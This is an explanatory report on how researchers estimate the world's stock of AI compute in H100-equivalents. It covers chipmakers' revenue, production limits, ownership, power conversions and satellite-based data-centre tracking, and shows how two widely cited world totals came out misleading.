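Until 2026 Google sold no TPUs to outsiders, so there was no sales revenue to divide. But Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that does the physical design, orders production from TSMC and publishes its accounts. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, and its executives have said that custom AI chips make up 65% to 70% of this, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other big customer that year, spent about $1 billion, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI uses the same method to estimate about $12 billion for 2025, and supports that figure with Google's capital spending and analysts' estimates.

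Nor does Google publish what it pays per chip, so Epoch AI starts from the cost of the parts: the processor, the memory, the packaging, and the circuit board and testing. For the TPU v7 they come to between $4,600 and $5,500. Broadcom keeps an estimated 50% to 65% of the selling price as gross margin, and the price follows:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin. The median estimate for the v7 is $12,000. Two outside reports put it at $12,000 and $13,000, though a research firm put it at $8,000.

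TPU production switches almost at once from one model to its successor, so the date of each switch matters to the compute estimate. At these prices, $1 billion buys about 74,000 H100e of TPU v5e but 226,000 of its successor, the v6e. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI took advice from experts and in January 2026 began to model faster moves to new generations and slightly lower margins for Broadcom. Its estimate of total TPU compute rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%.

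Amazon rents out its Trainium chips and also uses them itself, and it doesn't publish quarterly revenue from them. Epoch AI first estimated the total number of Trainium2 chips from the number in known data centers. Satellite images and company statements suggested that two campuses built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about a million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI then guessed what fraction of all Trainium2 chips these were, and its first published estimate of the total was 2.5 million. In February 2026, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted this figure in March. It implies that the two campuses held nearly three quarters of all Trainium2 chips, a larger share than Epoch AI had assumed.

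AMD sells its Instinct GPUs openly, but it reports their revenue together with that of its server processors. It said Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI has to estimate the GPUs' share of each quarter's data-centre revenue. Its estimate for the second quarter is 25% to 40% of $3.24 billion, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The rest of the method is the same as for Nvidia.

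Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei. It combines analysts' estimates of the number of chips and samples from a range of published speeds for each chip model. This gives 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Relying on a single analyst can change the result by more than the difference in chip totals. Bernstein counts 700,000 chips, an eighth fewer than Epoch AI's 800,000, but half of Bernstein's are the older 910B, compared with a quarter of Epoch AI's. At the same speeds per chip, Bernstein's count comes to about 390,000 H100e, which is 27% lower than Epoch AI's estimate and below its interval.

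Cambricon, a Beijing company and the smallest maker in the dataset, has the clearest accounts. Its annual report lists sales of 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small chips for other devices, which leaves about 110,000 of Cambricon's AI chip, the Siyuan 590. At 0.26 H100e each, these add less than 30,000 H100e.

| Maker | Coverage starts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
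| Nvidia | First quarter of 2022 | Revenue, prices and remarks to investors |
| Google | Last quarter of 2022 (partial) | Broadcom's revenue and the cost of parts |
| Amazon | First quarter of 2024 | Amazon's statement about Trainium2 |
| AMD | First quarter of 2024 | Data-centre revenue and prices |
| Huawei | First quarter of 2024 | Analysts' estimates of chips made or shipped |
| Cambricon | 2024 | Annual report |

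Epoch AI's count leaves out AI chips made by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI thinks the makers it leaves out probably account for less than 10% of the world's compute in total, though it says its research on most of them was shallow. If they accounted for 10%, the world total at the end of 2025 would be about 22 million H100e instead of 20 million.

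### The totals and the makers' shares

The dataset first appeared on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100e in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Nvidia data behind that figure ended in October 2025, though many people have quoted the figure as the world total for January 2026. The later figure of roughly 20 million covers chips sold by the end of December 2025, and is higher mainly because it includes the rest of the year's deliveries.

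Revisions also changed the total. The higher TPU estimate added compute, and the cut to Trainium2 removed about 0.7 million H100e. In a related dataset on chip ownership, Epoch AI overstated the total by about a million H100e until April 2026 because it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other". A total published in early 2026 can therefore differ by about 5% from a later total for the same date because of revisions alone.

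Adding up the rows of Epoch AI's January 2026 table, with Amazon's figure cut to match its disclosure, gives these shares of all compute sold since coverage began:

| Maker | H100e sold (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 | 66% |
| Google | 3.1 | 18% |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 7% |
| AMD | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 4% |

The Nvidia and Google rows stop around the end of October 2025, the AMD row at the end of September, and the other two at the end of December. Including the missing weeks would raise Nvidia's and Google's shares a little. Google's share of new sales has also been higher than its share of the stock. In the third quarter of 2025, it supplied about a fifth of the compute sold.

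No published world total for 2026 has turned up, although Epoch AI updated the sales dataset on 24 November, according to its *AI chips*. Makers had sold about 12 million H100e by the end of June 2025, and Epoch AI found that cumulative 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year. This implies that they had sold roughly 31 million H100e by the end of June 2026.

The data for TPUs run one quarter further than those for other chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice the second quarter's total. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. A year earlier, its estimate for a quarter's TPUs was 0.8 million H100e.

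### Why the growth rates differ

Epoch AI estimates that AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which means it doubles every seven months. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a slower rate. It found that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Over three years, sales would grow 36-fold at the first rate and 16-fold at the second.

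Both rates describe the compute sold per quarter, but they differ because they cover different years. The older one comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithm of every quarter's sales, so it averages 2023, when additions grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with the slower growth afterwards. The interval of 2.7 to 4.1 reflects the scatter of quarterly sales around that line. It doesn't allow for a change in the growth rate partway through, so the newer rate can lie outside it without contradicting it.

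Nvidia's sales alone show the same pattern. Its third-quarter sales were 74,000 H100e in 2022, 343,000 in 2023, 832,000 in 2024 and 2.4 million in 2025. They grew by a factor of 4.6, then 2.4, then 2.9, an average of 3.2 a year.

Nvidia's figures also avoid a problem with the world trend, which includes Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Some of the jump at the start of 2024 is therefore just wider coverage, and the rate of 3.3 is probably a little too high. The rate of 2.5 since 2024 isn't affected. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because it puts the three makers' share of production at less than 10% at the start of 2024, but its own table credits them with 232,000 of 925,000 H100e in the first quarter, which is a quarter of the total.

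Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown in 2026, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had recognised no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, and buyers who expect a much better chip in a few months have a reason to wait. A few more quarters of data should show whether sales pick up once Rubin ships in volume.

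Growth in the stock is a separate matter, because it depends on how large the year's additions are compared with the stock at the start:

growth of the stock = 1 + (compute added in the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

Makers added 13 million H100e in 2025 to the roughly 7 million sold earlier, so the stock grew by a factor of 1 + 13/7, or 2.9. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, at 32 million, the factor falls to 1 + 32/20, or 2.6. The stock can keep growing faster than sales for a while because the starting stock is still small relative to new sales. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth will settle at that rate too.

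Growth rates from the first years of Epoch AI's dataset are of little use. The dataset leaves out chips sold before 2022, so the stock starts from zero and its early growth is exaggerated.

### The ceiling set by production

A second way to count chips is to start at the factory. A modern AI chip needs three scarce components. The first is logic silicon, which TSMC and a few others print on round wafers and cut into pieces called dies. The processor then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that can deliver data very quickly. To join the two, TSMC mounts them side by side on a common base, in a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). A shortage of any one component limits output:

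chips made ≤ the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (CoWoS capacity in chips) and (HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip)

Suppose that one quarter's supply is enough dies for 1.5 million chips, enough packaging capacity for 1.2 million, and 288 million GB of HBM (all invented figures). A GB300 needs 288 GB, so makers can produce at most 1 million of them, even with more wafers. If they made H200s instead, which need only 141 GB each, there would be enough memory for 2 million, but packaging would limit production to 1.2 million. The 1 million GB300s are worth 2.5 million H100e, about twice as much as the 1.2 million H200s. Estimating compute from a limit on chip production therefore requires knowing which chips the factories are making.

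Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components estimates the supply of each component separately. It derives wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, interpolates CoWoS supply between reports of monthly capacity, and bases HBM supply on suppliers' statements and market estimates. It then uses chip volumes from the sales dataset to calculate how much of each component the chips used. Makers use components well before they sell the finished chips, so the calculation shifts each quarter's use to an earlier date. It also allows for chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not yet sold.

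This is more a consistency test than an independent count, because the chip volumes come from the sales estimate. The Nvidia chips in the example quarter contain nearly 240 million GB of HBM, assuming all the Hopper chips were H200s. If memory makers had supplied Nvidia with much less than that in the preceding months, either the sales estimate would have to be too high or the assumed delay would have to be wrong. A result below the ceiling is weaker evidence, because some components end up in other companies' chips or in warehouses.

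A company can also sell more chips than it makes for a time by drawing on inventory. Cambricon made about 25,000 chips in 2024 and sold about 39,000, counting all its product lines. In 2025 it made about 10,000 more than it sold. Production therefore limits sales over several years, but not strictly in each year.

In one case, an estimate based on chip production did better than one based largely on data centres. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year, based on the CoWoS capacity TSMC had set aside for Amazon. Epoch AI first estimated 2 million, largely from data centres, then lowered its estimate to 1.1 million after Amazon's disclosure. One good forecast doesn't show that the method is reliable, and the split of Amazon's total between 2024 and 2025 is itself an estimate. But factory capacity can help identify a figure that is far too high, even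 when a company sells no chips and reports no revenue from them.

The component figures are also useful for export policy. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, recent US policy on H200 licences requires exporters to show that sales to China won't reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. To judge that, officials need to know how much of the world's HBM and packaging capacity a given number of H200s would use.

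### The AI 2027 forecast and later projections

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated the world total at 10 million H100e as of that March. It projected that the total would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million by December 2027, though that rate gives 93 million when compounded exactly. The table compares the forecast with more than a year of later counts of chips sold, using the 2.25-fold rate to fill in the forecast's intermediate dates.

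| Date | AI 2027 forecast (million H100e) | Based on Epoch AI's data (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 10 | 9.3 |
| End of December 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| End of June 2026 | 28 | 31 |
| End of December 2026 | 41 | about 51 (projection) |

The last row assumes that makers will sell 20 million H100e in the second half of 2026, 2.5 times the 8 million they sold in the second half of 2025. That would raise the total from 31 million in mid-2026 to 51 million at the end of the year.

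The forecast has held up well so far, though it has been slightly too low. The starting levels agree to within 10%, which is closer than the uncertainty in the data would lead us to expect, and the gap since then comes from faster growth than forecast. If installation takes one quarter, roughly 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and the forecast was slightly too high by that measure. Either way, it was much more accurate than extrapolating the 3.3-fold trend would have been. Makers sold between 5 and 6 million H100e in the first half of 2025, so 3.3-fold growth would have meant about 18 million in the first half of 2026. The actual figure was nearer 11 million.

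The forecast's end point now looks reachable without much further growth. Starting from 51 million at the end of 2026:

- If makers sell no more per month in 2027 than in the second half of 2026, they add 40 million H100e, and the total reaches about 91 million.
- If they sell twice as much in 2027 as in the whole of 2026, the total reaches about 113 million.
- If sales grow 2.5-fold again, it reaches about 129 million and passes 100 million around September 2027.

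All three are projections of chips sold, and each starts from a figure for December 2026 that is itself a projection.

Companies' own plans fit the middle and upper cases best. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier, and that it expects $21.7 billion in the fourth. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the AI business might double in 2027. Compute may not grow at the same rate as revenue, because chips differ in how much compute they provide per dollar. At Epoch AI's prices, $1 billion buys about 194,000 H100e of TPU v7, somewhat less than it bought of the cheaper v6e, so compute could grow more slowly than revenue during a switch from v6e to v7. A new model with more compute per dollar would have the opposite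 effect. Tan also has an incentive to sound optimistic because his company sells the chips.

Broadcom's new customers will make it harder to estimate Google's purchases from Broadcom's accounts. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom and two investment firms plan to enable more than 20 gigawatts of compute for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. If the chips were as efficient as the TPU v7 and half the power went to cooling, networking and other overheads, 20 gigawatts would run about 24 million H100e. That is more than all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, though only the first gigawatt, for Anthropic, was being deployed when Broadcom reported its results.

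## Locating compute by owner, data centre and power use

An analyst can use a chipmaker's revenue to estimate how many chips exist, but not to tell which buildings they are in. To locate the chips, researchers work out who bought them, look for the data centres that hold them, or convert a company's power capacity into H100e. These methods overlap because estimates for owners draw on research into particular sites, and estimates for sites depend heavily on power figures.

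### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announced a dataset that divides the chips in its sales estimates among their buyers. Custom chips are easy to assign, because Google had sold no TPUs to outsiders by the end of 2025 and Amazon owns the Trainium chips it rents out. Nvidia and AMD chips are harder to assign, because the makers don't publish how many each customer bought. Epoch AI divides them using analysts' estimates, financial reports, buyers' capital spending and its own research on large data centres.

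*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) makes a simple estimate of Microsoft's H100s from its share of Nvidia's revenue. Microsoft probably accounted for 19% of that revenue in 2023. If it kept that share in 2024 and bought the same mix of products as other customers, it received 19% of all H100s. Nvidia had shipped between 2.5 and 4.5 million, so Microsoft would have received between 475,000 and 855,000. This range reflects only the uncertainty about Nvidia's shipments, and allowing for error in the 19% share would widen it.

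The five largest US hyperscalers (companies that run data centres on a huge scale) are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. To raise their share to 71%, they must have bought more than 71% of the compute sold in between. Google owned roughly 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and Meta about 2.3 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world stock, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

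These are shares of chips sold since 2022, including those not yet installed. The 71% is about 14 million H100e, of which perhaps 10 or 11 million were running if installation took one quarter. Full reports from these five companies would cover most of the world's compute. An authority could use the ownership estimates to decide which companies to ask, but not where to send inspectors, because each company has data centres in many places.

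### Who uses them

The developers of the leading AI models own little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use compute owned by their parent companies, which also need it for other work. Epoch AI therefore estimates use separately from ownership, with different evidence for each developer.

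| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Power capacity estimated by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
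| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about two sites |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of operating compute if about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and about half if only 12 million were.

DeepMind's interval is the widest, and the calculation shows why:

1. Google owned 4.98 million H100e, made up of 3.73 million in TPUs and 1.23 million in Nvidia chips. (The medians don't add up exactly.)
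2. About 69% of this was running, because the rest had arrived too recently. That leaves 3.42 million.
3. According to Google's finance chief, about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that 35% of this half ran DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers.
4. The other half served Google's own products and research. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 57% of it.
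5. Together, these shares give DeepMind 46% of Google's running compute, or 1.58 million H100e.

The guesses in steps 3 and 4 range from 20% to 60% and from 40% to 80%, respectively. The two low ends give about 1.0 million H100e, and the two high ends give 2.4 million. Uncertainty about how Google divides its compute would therefore produce almost the entire interval even if the chip count were exactly right.

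Outside evidence narrows the guesses only a little. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year and used about 900,000 H100e for it, so about a million H100e for DeepMind's research is plausible. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at roughly 40% of Google's compute. If Google Cloud took half, only 10% would be left for search, advertising, YouTube and the consumer version of Gemini, which seems too little. Epoch AI also notes that the finance chief didn't specify whether "half" referred to computing capacity, power or money.

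Meta's compute is similarly hard to divide between its AI lab and other uses. Its systems for recommending posts and advertisements run on thousands of GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the lab gets about half of the total, based on analysts' remarks and Meta's stated priorities.

Even when a developer rents all its compute, what counts as its use is debatable. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own servers, which could require up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. Epoch AI leaves this compute out because OpenAI neither paid for it nor controlled it. Including it could raise OpenAI's total to about 2.2 million H100e. Amazon and Google also sell access to Anthropic's models, but Epoch AI includes that compute because Anthropic pays for it. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore not strictly comparable.

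Owners and renters are also becoming harder to separate. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Memphis, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026, so Google, the largest owner of AI compute, will also be a tenant. An inspector can start with the owner to count chips, but may also need the tenant's cooperation to learn what the chips are doing.

### From megawatts to H100e

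OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total compute over time, and it did so in units of power. Its capacity tripled from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in December 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, and reached 1.9 GW in December 2025. Converting these to H100e requires knowing how much power each chip needs, including its share of everything around it:

H100e = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × IT overhead) × H100e per chip

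IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. Server power per chip includes the ordinary processors, memory and fans in the same machine. The IT overhead factor covers equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches and storage. Epoch AI uses a central value of 1.14, with a range of 1.00 to 1.35.

The table applies that overhead to four Nvidia chips. For Trainium2 it uses Epoch AI's direct estimate of 871 watts.

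| Chip | Server power per chip (watts) | IT power per chip (watts) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 | 926 | 340 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,275 | 1,454 | 690 |
| GB200 | 1,833 | 2,090 | 1,210 |
| GB300 | 1,944 | 2,216 | 1,140 |
| Trainium2 | – | 871 | 750 |

A 100-megawatt data centre could hold 34,000 H100e of A100s or 121,000 H100e of GB200s. To estimate its compute, an analyst needs to know the chip generation as well as the power figure.

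OpenAI has not published its mix of chips. It used mostly Nvidia hardware on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year matched what Nvidia had sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier. In a simplified version of the result, OpenAI had 1.48 Hopper chips (H100s or H200s) for every Blackwell chip (counted as a GB200) at the end of 2025. The 1.9 GW then converts as follows:

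1. A group of 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell draws 1.48 × 1,454 + 2,090 = about 4,240 watts.
2. The same group provides 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e.
3. Dividing 1.9 billion watts by 4,240 gives 448,000 groups, or 663,000 Hoppers and 448,000 Blackwells.
4. These provide 448,000 × 4.01 = 1.80 million H100e.

The Blackwells use half the power and provide 63% of the compute. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes the less efficient A100s, has a median of 1.74 million.

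The estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips. OpenAI would have had 1.3 million H100e if all 1.9 GW had gone to Hoppers, and 2.3 million if it had all gone to GB200s. A longer delay between sale and installation lowers the estimate, because Nvidia only began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's figure means IT power or the power of the whole facility. The ratio between the two is called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

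PUE = power of the whole facility ÷ IT power

Epoch AI considers ratios of facility power to IT power from 1.1 to 1.7. If the 1.9 GW is facility power, a ratio of 1.3 would leave 1.46 GW for computing, and the simplified calculation would give 1.4 million H100e instead of 1.8 million. Epoch AI gives only a 10% chance that the 1.9 GW is facility power, because technology companies usually quote IT power and a facility figure could imply surprisingly little compute, just over a million H100e.

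OpenAI's spending on compute provides a separate check on the estimate from power. A company's rented compute is roughly its yearly spending rate divided by the price of renting one H100e for a year (8,760 hours). OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, from which Epoch AI estimates 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with estimates of 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Spending is less reliable for estimating compute on a particular date because analysts have to infer the year-end rate from annual totals.

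The 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, and OpenAI might have had reasons to misstate its rival's power. If the figure is right, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power, yet it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have spent less because it added most of its compute late in the year, or because it paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Anthropic's chip mix is also uncertain, but raising Trainium2's share of its power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e.

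Analysts also convert in the other direction, from chips to power. Pilz and colleagues multiply a chip's rated power by 2.03 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, then by the PUE. For an H100, which is rated at 700 watts, the first step gives 1,421 watts, within about 2% of Epoch AI's figure. They use 2.03 for every type of chip, although the real overhead varies. Their estimates have a correlation of 0.97 with the power that owners report, but a correlation can be high even if every estimate is wrong by the same factor.

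### From a satellite image to a capacity estimate

Data centre chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually on the roof or beside the building, where it is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, satellite images and its earlier research. It then studies images, permits and company statements for each site, and uses models to estimate IT power, compute and cost. Images taken over time show when new buildings and cooling equipment appear.

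Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator. As a rule of thumb, the buildings should be less than 10 km apart. They don't have to be networked together, so a data centre in these records can contain several clusters, or chips that could not easily work on one task.

SpaceX's Colossus 1 and 2 are among the best documented sites because SpaceX has published many details about them. The table combines Epoch AI's timeline with a later statement by Elon Musk, recorded in State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*.

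| Date | Chips added | Total at both sites (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 Hoppers at Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| By February 2025 | 100,000 Hoppers at Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| During 2025 | 30,000 Blackwells at Colossus 1 | 276,000 |
| By October 2025 | 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 | 554,000 |
| By April 2026 | 110,000 GB300s at Colossus 2 | 832,000 |
| By 25 September 2026 | 330,000 GB300s at Colossus 2 | 1.67 million |

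The September total is higher than Epoch AI's mid-2026 estimate of about 1.4 million H100e, as expected if SpaceX was still adding chips over the summer. The September total is based on a social media post by the chief executive, so it is less reliable than the figures in the earlier rows.

Estimating capacity on a date between two rows requires interpolation. The second batch of Hoppers arrived between September 2024 and February 2025, so a steady pace would have put about 70% of it online by the end of December 2024. Epoch AI uses a range of 40% to 95%, which gives 140,000 to 195,000 H100e for that date. In Epoch AI's satellite-based model, Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 GPUs in January 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 allows a one-in-three chance that part of the next batch was already running.

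SpaceX reported a capacity of 1.0 GW for 31 March 2026, which supports this timeline. According to the power table above, the chips listed up to April 2026 would need about 830 MW of IT power, or 1.0 GW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.2. Without the 110,000 GB300s, the facility would need only 0.7 GW. If SpaceX was quoting power for the whole facility, most of that batch was probably in place by the end of March.

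Most owners reveal less. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100e. The estimate is based on satellite images, regulatory filings and assumptions about which TPUs were available when Google built each part. Epoch AI labels the claim that DeepMind uses the site "speculative". It projects that the site will have 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,300 H100e per megawatt. That is nearly twice the figure for GB200s, so Epoch AI must be assuming much more efficient chips than the site has now.

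Identifying the chips is the weakest part of such an estimate, because satellite images show cooling equipment but not the servers inside. If an analyst measures a building's power correctly but assumes GB200s where the owner has installed H100s, the compute estimate will be about 75% too high. Outsiders also have difficulty checking Epoch AI's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis has a rival model that also uses satellite images, but the company sells access to it to other companies.

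### How much compute is documented

Before Epoch AI began estimating capacity from satellite images, the main public record of AI clusters was a dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled from announcements. They ran automated web searches covering January 2019 to March 2025, used a language model to extract the names of possible systems from more than 20,000 websites, and researched those systems. They included a system if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading one at the time. That threshold was about 2,000 H100e in March 2025.

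They also tested the dataset's coverage and concluded that it included 10–20% of the performance of all existing AI clusters in March 2025. In one test, the dataset contained 1.2 million of the estimated 9.6–13.1 million AI chips made by then, or 9–12.5%. Coverage was best for H100s and H200s, at 20–37%, and below 4% for Google's TPUs.

Another test compared the dataset with public claims about how many chips particular companies owned at the end of 2024:

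| Company | Publicly claimed | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 H100s | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 H100s | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 H100s | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 Hoppers | 8,000 | 3% |
| Tencent | 230,000 Hoppers | none | 0% |
| Amazon | 200,000 H100s | none | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 H100s | none | 0% |

The researchers caution that nobody can verify the claimed totals. They also left out systems that might be spread over several sites, such as clusters of 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced without giving locations, so some of the zeros reflect vague announcements rather than no announcement at all.

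Several incentives explain the low coverage. Companies may announce their largest cluster to impress investors but have little to gain from describing smaller ones. Nvidia and AMD want to advertise their customers' successes, while Google used its TPUs itself and had less reason to publicise them. Chinese owners may want to avoid attention from US regulators.

A note to the *GPU Clusters* dataset (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes its distribution as "broadly representative" despite the gaps. This is more believable for countries than for companies. Measured against a market research firm's totals, the dataset's coverage of China is also 10–20%, so the gaps may not greatly favour either the United States or China. But the dataset misses more than 96% of TPUs, which made up almost a fifth of the compute sold by late 2025, so it can't be used to compare Google with Meta.

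Epoch AI's data on individual data centres covers a much larger share of AI compute than it did at first. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 large US sites with about 2.5 million H100e, around 15% of the compute delivered by then. The collection had grown to 75 sites by 4 August 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI Data Centers*, 2026) and to 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, by 16 September (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*, 2026). Epoch AI updated the data again on 23 November, but no newer coverage figure was found.

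If the 44% is a share of a total close to the 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026, the 86 sites hold almost 14 million H100e, an average of about 160,000 each. Researchers tend to find the biggest sites first, so the remaining 56% is probably spread over many more sites, and each further percentage point is likely to take more work to locate. Only three of the 86 sites are in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of public evidence.

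### Two misleading totals

Two world totals derived from the GPU clusters dataset differ by a factor of 57. The larger is 79 million H100e across ten countries in 2025, which Voronoi presented as the capacity of 496 clusters that these countries "collectively operate". Chipmakers had sold only about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of that year.

The number appears to come from TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking that cites Epoch AI's dataset. Its ten country figures add up to 79 million H100e, and its cluster counts add up to 496. It lists 39.7 million H100e for the United States and 23.1 million for the United Arab Emirates. It also lists about 188,000 chips for the Emirates, which would make each chip worth 123 H100e, compared with 2.5 for a GB300.

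Planned sites explain nearly all of the excess. Epoch AI marks each cluster in the dataset as existing or planned, and these seven planned entries alone come to 63 million H100e:

| Planned entry | H100e (millions) | Planned for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, phase 2 | 20 | 2030 |
| Rumoured $200 billion Meta campus | 20 | 2030 |
| Meta campus in Louisiana | 5.1 | 2030 |
| Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, phase 3 | 5.1 | 2027 |
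| 3 GW site in South Korea | 5.1 | 2028 |
| DataVolt site in Neom, Saudi Arabia, phase 2 | 5.1 | 2031 |
| Stargate UAE, phase 2 | 2.5 | 2029 |

Another 16 planned entries bring the sum to about 75 million, or 94% of the total. Epoch AI rated the rumoured Meta campus "unlikely". It had no chip counts for the largest entries, so it made what it called very rough estimates from the announced power and completion date. The Abu Dhabi entry implies about 4,000 H100e per megawatt, more than three times the figure for GB200s.

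Adding up the entries also counts some compute twice. Stargate UAE is part of the Abu Dhabi campus, but each has its own row, and the entry for Abilene's third phase includes the chips of the earlier phases. Pilz and colleagues avoided these errors in their analysis. From 825 entries, they removed 113 planned systems, 92 possible duplicates and 150 others that were outside their definition, too uncertain or possibly spread over several sites, leaving 470. When calculating countries' shares, they also dropped any system that a newer entry had replaced.

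A total that leaves out planned sites can still be incomplete. State of AI Report's index of GPU clusters, with data up to 1 October 2026, separates chips that are deployed, being installed or only announced. At Abilene, for instance, it lists at least 131,000 GPUs as being installed and 450,000 as the target. But the index relies mostly on what owners disclose, and its list of Hopper clusters has only one Microsoft entry, a machine with 14,400 H100s. Adding up the deployed chips would therefore give a world total that is far too low.

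The smaller of the two misleading totals comes from a chart in Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, proposes that middle-sized economies build advanced AI together. The chart, titled "Global Distribution of AI Compute in October 2025", gives the United States 1,079,000 H100e, China 231,000 and the G7 countries other than the United States 79,000. A note lists Epoch AI's GPU clusters dataset as the source, but neither the chart nor the note mentions that the dataset covers only a fraction of existing compute.

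The three figures add up to 1.4 million H100e, about 9% of the roughly 16 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of September 2025. The dataset's partial coverage is enough to explain the gap. Its estimated coverage of 10–20% was for March 2025, when chipmakers had sold about 9.3 million H100e, so one would expect it to contain 0.9 to 1.9 million. Between March and October, the world stock grew much faster than the dataset. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100e and Google owned about 5 million, both more than the chart's total.

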